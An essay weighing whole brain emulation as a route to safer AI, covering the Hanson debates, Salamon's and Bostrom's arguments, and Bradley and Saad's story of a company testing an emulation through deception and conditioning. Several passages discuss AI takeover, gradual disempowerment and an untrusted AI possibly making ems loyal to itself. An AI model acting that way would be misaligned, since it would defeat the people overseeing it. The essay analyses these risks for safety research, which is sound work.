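How far human values can drift matters a great deal for ems. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate on this between Hanson and a speaker called Katja. She argues that a core of human values, such as wanting to be happy, has hardly changed and that biology may hold it in place, while an AI could value anything. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do and that anthropology shows how flexible humans are. In a passage quoted under bgarfinkel's post, he says ems will inherit this flexibility and may add to it by modifying their brains directly.

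Ems have a real advantage over AI if Katja is right, at least until someone edits the core, but starting with human values gives much less protection if Hanson is right. A defender of the em world therefore can't comfortably argue both that ems are safe because they are human and that humans can come to value almost anything.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would have time to react. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's view that biological humans would be slower and less competent than ems but would "do fine" as a group. He thought some firms would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the world. The critic objects that this describes a world where superhuman AI exists and hasn't killed everyone, which is the point in dispute. Hanson answered in the comments that an AI's intelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth,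 because at that stage it wasn't yet very intelligent. Another commenter replied that developers have no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt training when one appears.

Hanson's reply is a fair challenge to scenarios in which one small project overtakes the world unnoticed. But it does not apply to gradual disempowerment, where the owners see what is happening and continue because it is profitable.

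### Emulation as a safer route to advanced AI

Some researchers have hoped that ems could prevent an AI catastrophe. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of general AI safer.

Salamon's talk, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gives two reasons. We know a lot about human psychology, so people could choose whom to emulate and design institutions for ems in advance. Ems could also keep up with the AI programmes they studied or supervised, because faster computers would speed up both, while human supervisors would stay at the same speed.

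Ems could also give a project with a short lead much more time for research. A project with a four-year lead in emulation, as long as the United States' lead with the atomic bomb, could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed. They would then have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before a rival caught up. But djbinder estimates that today's chips could run an em at only about five times human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead would give researchers 20 years, and a six-month lead would give them two and a half. The extra time would help only if the project spent it on safety.

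Salamon did not think an em world could last. If human researchers can design advanced AI, ems can do it faster, so emulation would lead to AI anyway unless research stopped permanently. The proposal was to reach AI from a better starting point.

That depends on the ems being trustworthy. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. An early emulation might have none of these qualities and still be clever enough to do research.

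Bostrom raised two objections in his book *Superintelligence*. The first is that emulation would add a dangerous transition without removing the later one to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on the book, summarises his view that emulation probably makes the first transition less risky, but that it is unclear whether it lowers the total risk once a second transition follows. If going straight to AI carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulation carried 8%, emulation would have to cut the later risk from AI to below 13% to reduce the total. Cutting it only to 15% would leave a combined risk of about 22%.

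According to the same summary, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that humans can work out how to control AI and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. It makes less sense for someone who fears a world of many competing powers, which Hanson predicts.

Bostrom also objects that emulation research might produce something else first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he expects crude emulation to yield a distorted, roughly human mind before a faithful one. Even before that, the research would probably help people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone. Such an AI might have a brain's abilities without any person's values. Salamon acknowledged the problem, since faster hardware, better brain scans and better neuroscience help with both emulation and neuromorphic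 AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, arguing that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be wonderful, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. It expects most projects that make progress to end up in that range.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask instead what would make the arrival of ems more or less dangerous. They conclude that an earlier arrival is broadly safer, because computers would still be slower and the change would be more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would be more emulated people at the start, which could mean less power for whoever came first.

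Eckersley and Sandberg think much depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the software would make it safer. If processors are easy to steal, a hostile group could seize the hardware on which an entire population lives, or fill it with its own copies, and publishing the software might make things worse. They lean towards the first case and tentatively recommend open research.

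### What is left of the proposal

AI came before ems, so they can no longer guide its arrival. They could still help supervise more advanced systems, but they would have to appear soon, and Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

AI could bring that date forward. Bradley and Saad (2025) note in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that there are promising ways to automate parts of emulation research, and that the field may also benefit if AI causes explosive growth in many fields. Salamon had already suggested a version of the plan in which a partly controlled AI would build emulations, which would then build or supervise a more advanced AI.

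Under this plan, an AI that can't be trusted with power would assemble whole minds, and no human could check the result synapse by synapse. The AI might make the ems loyal to itself. djbinder estimates that the ems would arrive more than a year after general AI, so developers would have to hold back stronger systems in the meantime. If they managed that, they could also use the time for other safety research, without creating any new people.

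The spillover objection has also weakened, though not as much. Developers have built very capable AI without copying the brain, so a discovery about neurons may matter less to them than Bostrom feared. It could still matter if the brain turns out to learn far more efficiently than current AI does.

The advice to emulate sooner has become somewhat weaker as more data centres have been built. djbinder thinks the world's AI hardware could run 2,000 ems today. If that hardware grows a thousandfold before anyone completes the first em, it will be able to run about two million almost immediately.

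Emulation makes the most sense as a safety plan if governments have halted more advanced AI for decades. Bradley and Saad imagine such a world, in which something horrible happens to the first emulation.

### Keeping minds safe and treating them well

In their story, AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to ban larger AI models. By 2080, a company called OpenMind is trying emulation instead. Its first human emulation, Emma, begins as an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of confused processing before she can think coherently.

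OpenMind then has to make sure she is safe. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory if she chooses badly. It makes her feel fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It tests whether she stays loyal after betrayal and bereavement. When she tires, it resets her to a state in which she believes she has just had a holiday. This takes just under two calendar years, during which she experiences about ten million years. Copies of her then go through about ten billion more years of tests before the company sells her.

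Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her. OpenMind creates her purely for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, and deceives, brainwashes and spies on her. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They argue that ordinary safety methods could easily inflict each of these wrongs, and that a decent developer would have to avoid or justify every one. They don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of them.

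OpenMind's obvious excuses are weak. Giving Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall wouldn't justify harming her, just as getting a colleague a pay rise doesn't entitle you to steal $1,000 from her. If every company argues that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, they create the race they are afraid of. Nor could OpenMind get Emma's informed consent to many of the tests, because they work only if she doesn't know about them.

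Doubt about whether she is conscious doesn't excuse much either. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, the ten billion years of testing would count, in expectation, as 100 million years of human life. They conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they can treat them properly, not that anyone should release unaligned ones.

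The same reasoning applies to conventional AI that might be conscious, but the conflict is sharper with ems, because a copy of a particular person would remember having rights and might have a husband or daughter outside. She would also need less reshaping than Emma, since a company could choose someone decent instead of building a character out of averages. That would avoid some of the brainwashing, but the company still wouldn't know how she would behave after a century at a thousand times human speed.

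Finding out would require the methods that Salamon described, such as testing an em repeatedly, restarting it from the same file and placing it in a tightly monitored role. Salamon compared this to a panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and admitted that moral objections might rule it out. Much of the safety advantage of ems comes from treating them in ways that would be criminal if done to a biological person. Without those methods, ems would be ordinary people with great power, and nobody has a good record of controlling such people.

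### Emulation after aligned AI

Most of this conflict disappears if aligned AI comes first and does the dangerous work. Nobody would then need ems as supervisors or cheap labour, so nobody would need to test their loyalty by deceiving them. Society could decide how many ems to create and why.

It could also set the terms for creating and running ems. Each em might own its file, which nobody could copy without the em's agreement, and be free to pause, leave or refuse work. Anyone who created an em might have to pay for its upkeep in advance. At the $5,000 a year in the earlier example and a 5% return, that would take a fund of $100,000. Engineers would still have to work through the first faulty emulations, but without a commercial race they could stop whenever a test seemed cruel.

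Aligned AI would make these choices possible but wouldn't guarantee them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that getting each AI to do what its makers want is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies and countries would still compete. An obedient AI could also help a dictator make a billion copies of himself. But limits on copying would be easier to keep than in Hanson's scenario. If AI worked more cheaply than ems, a country would gain no economic advantage by allowing unlimited copying.

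If we wait, some people who might have lived on as ems will die first. *Superintelligence 27* notes that concern for people alive today therefore favours speed. Preserving the brains of those who die could allow some of them to be emulated later, but neuroscientists disagree about whether a preserved brain keeps enough information to recover its memories.
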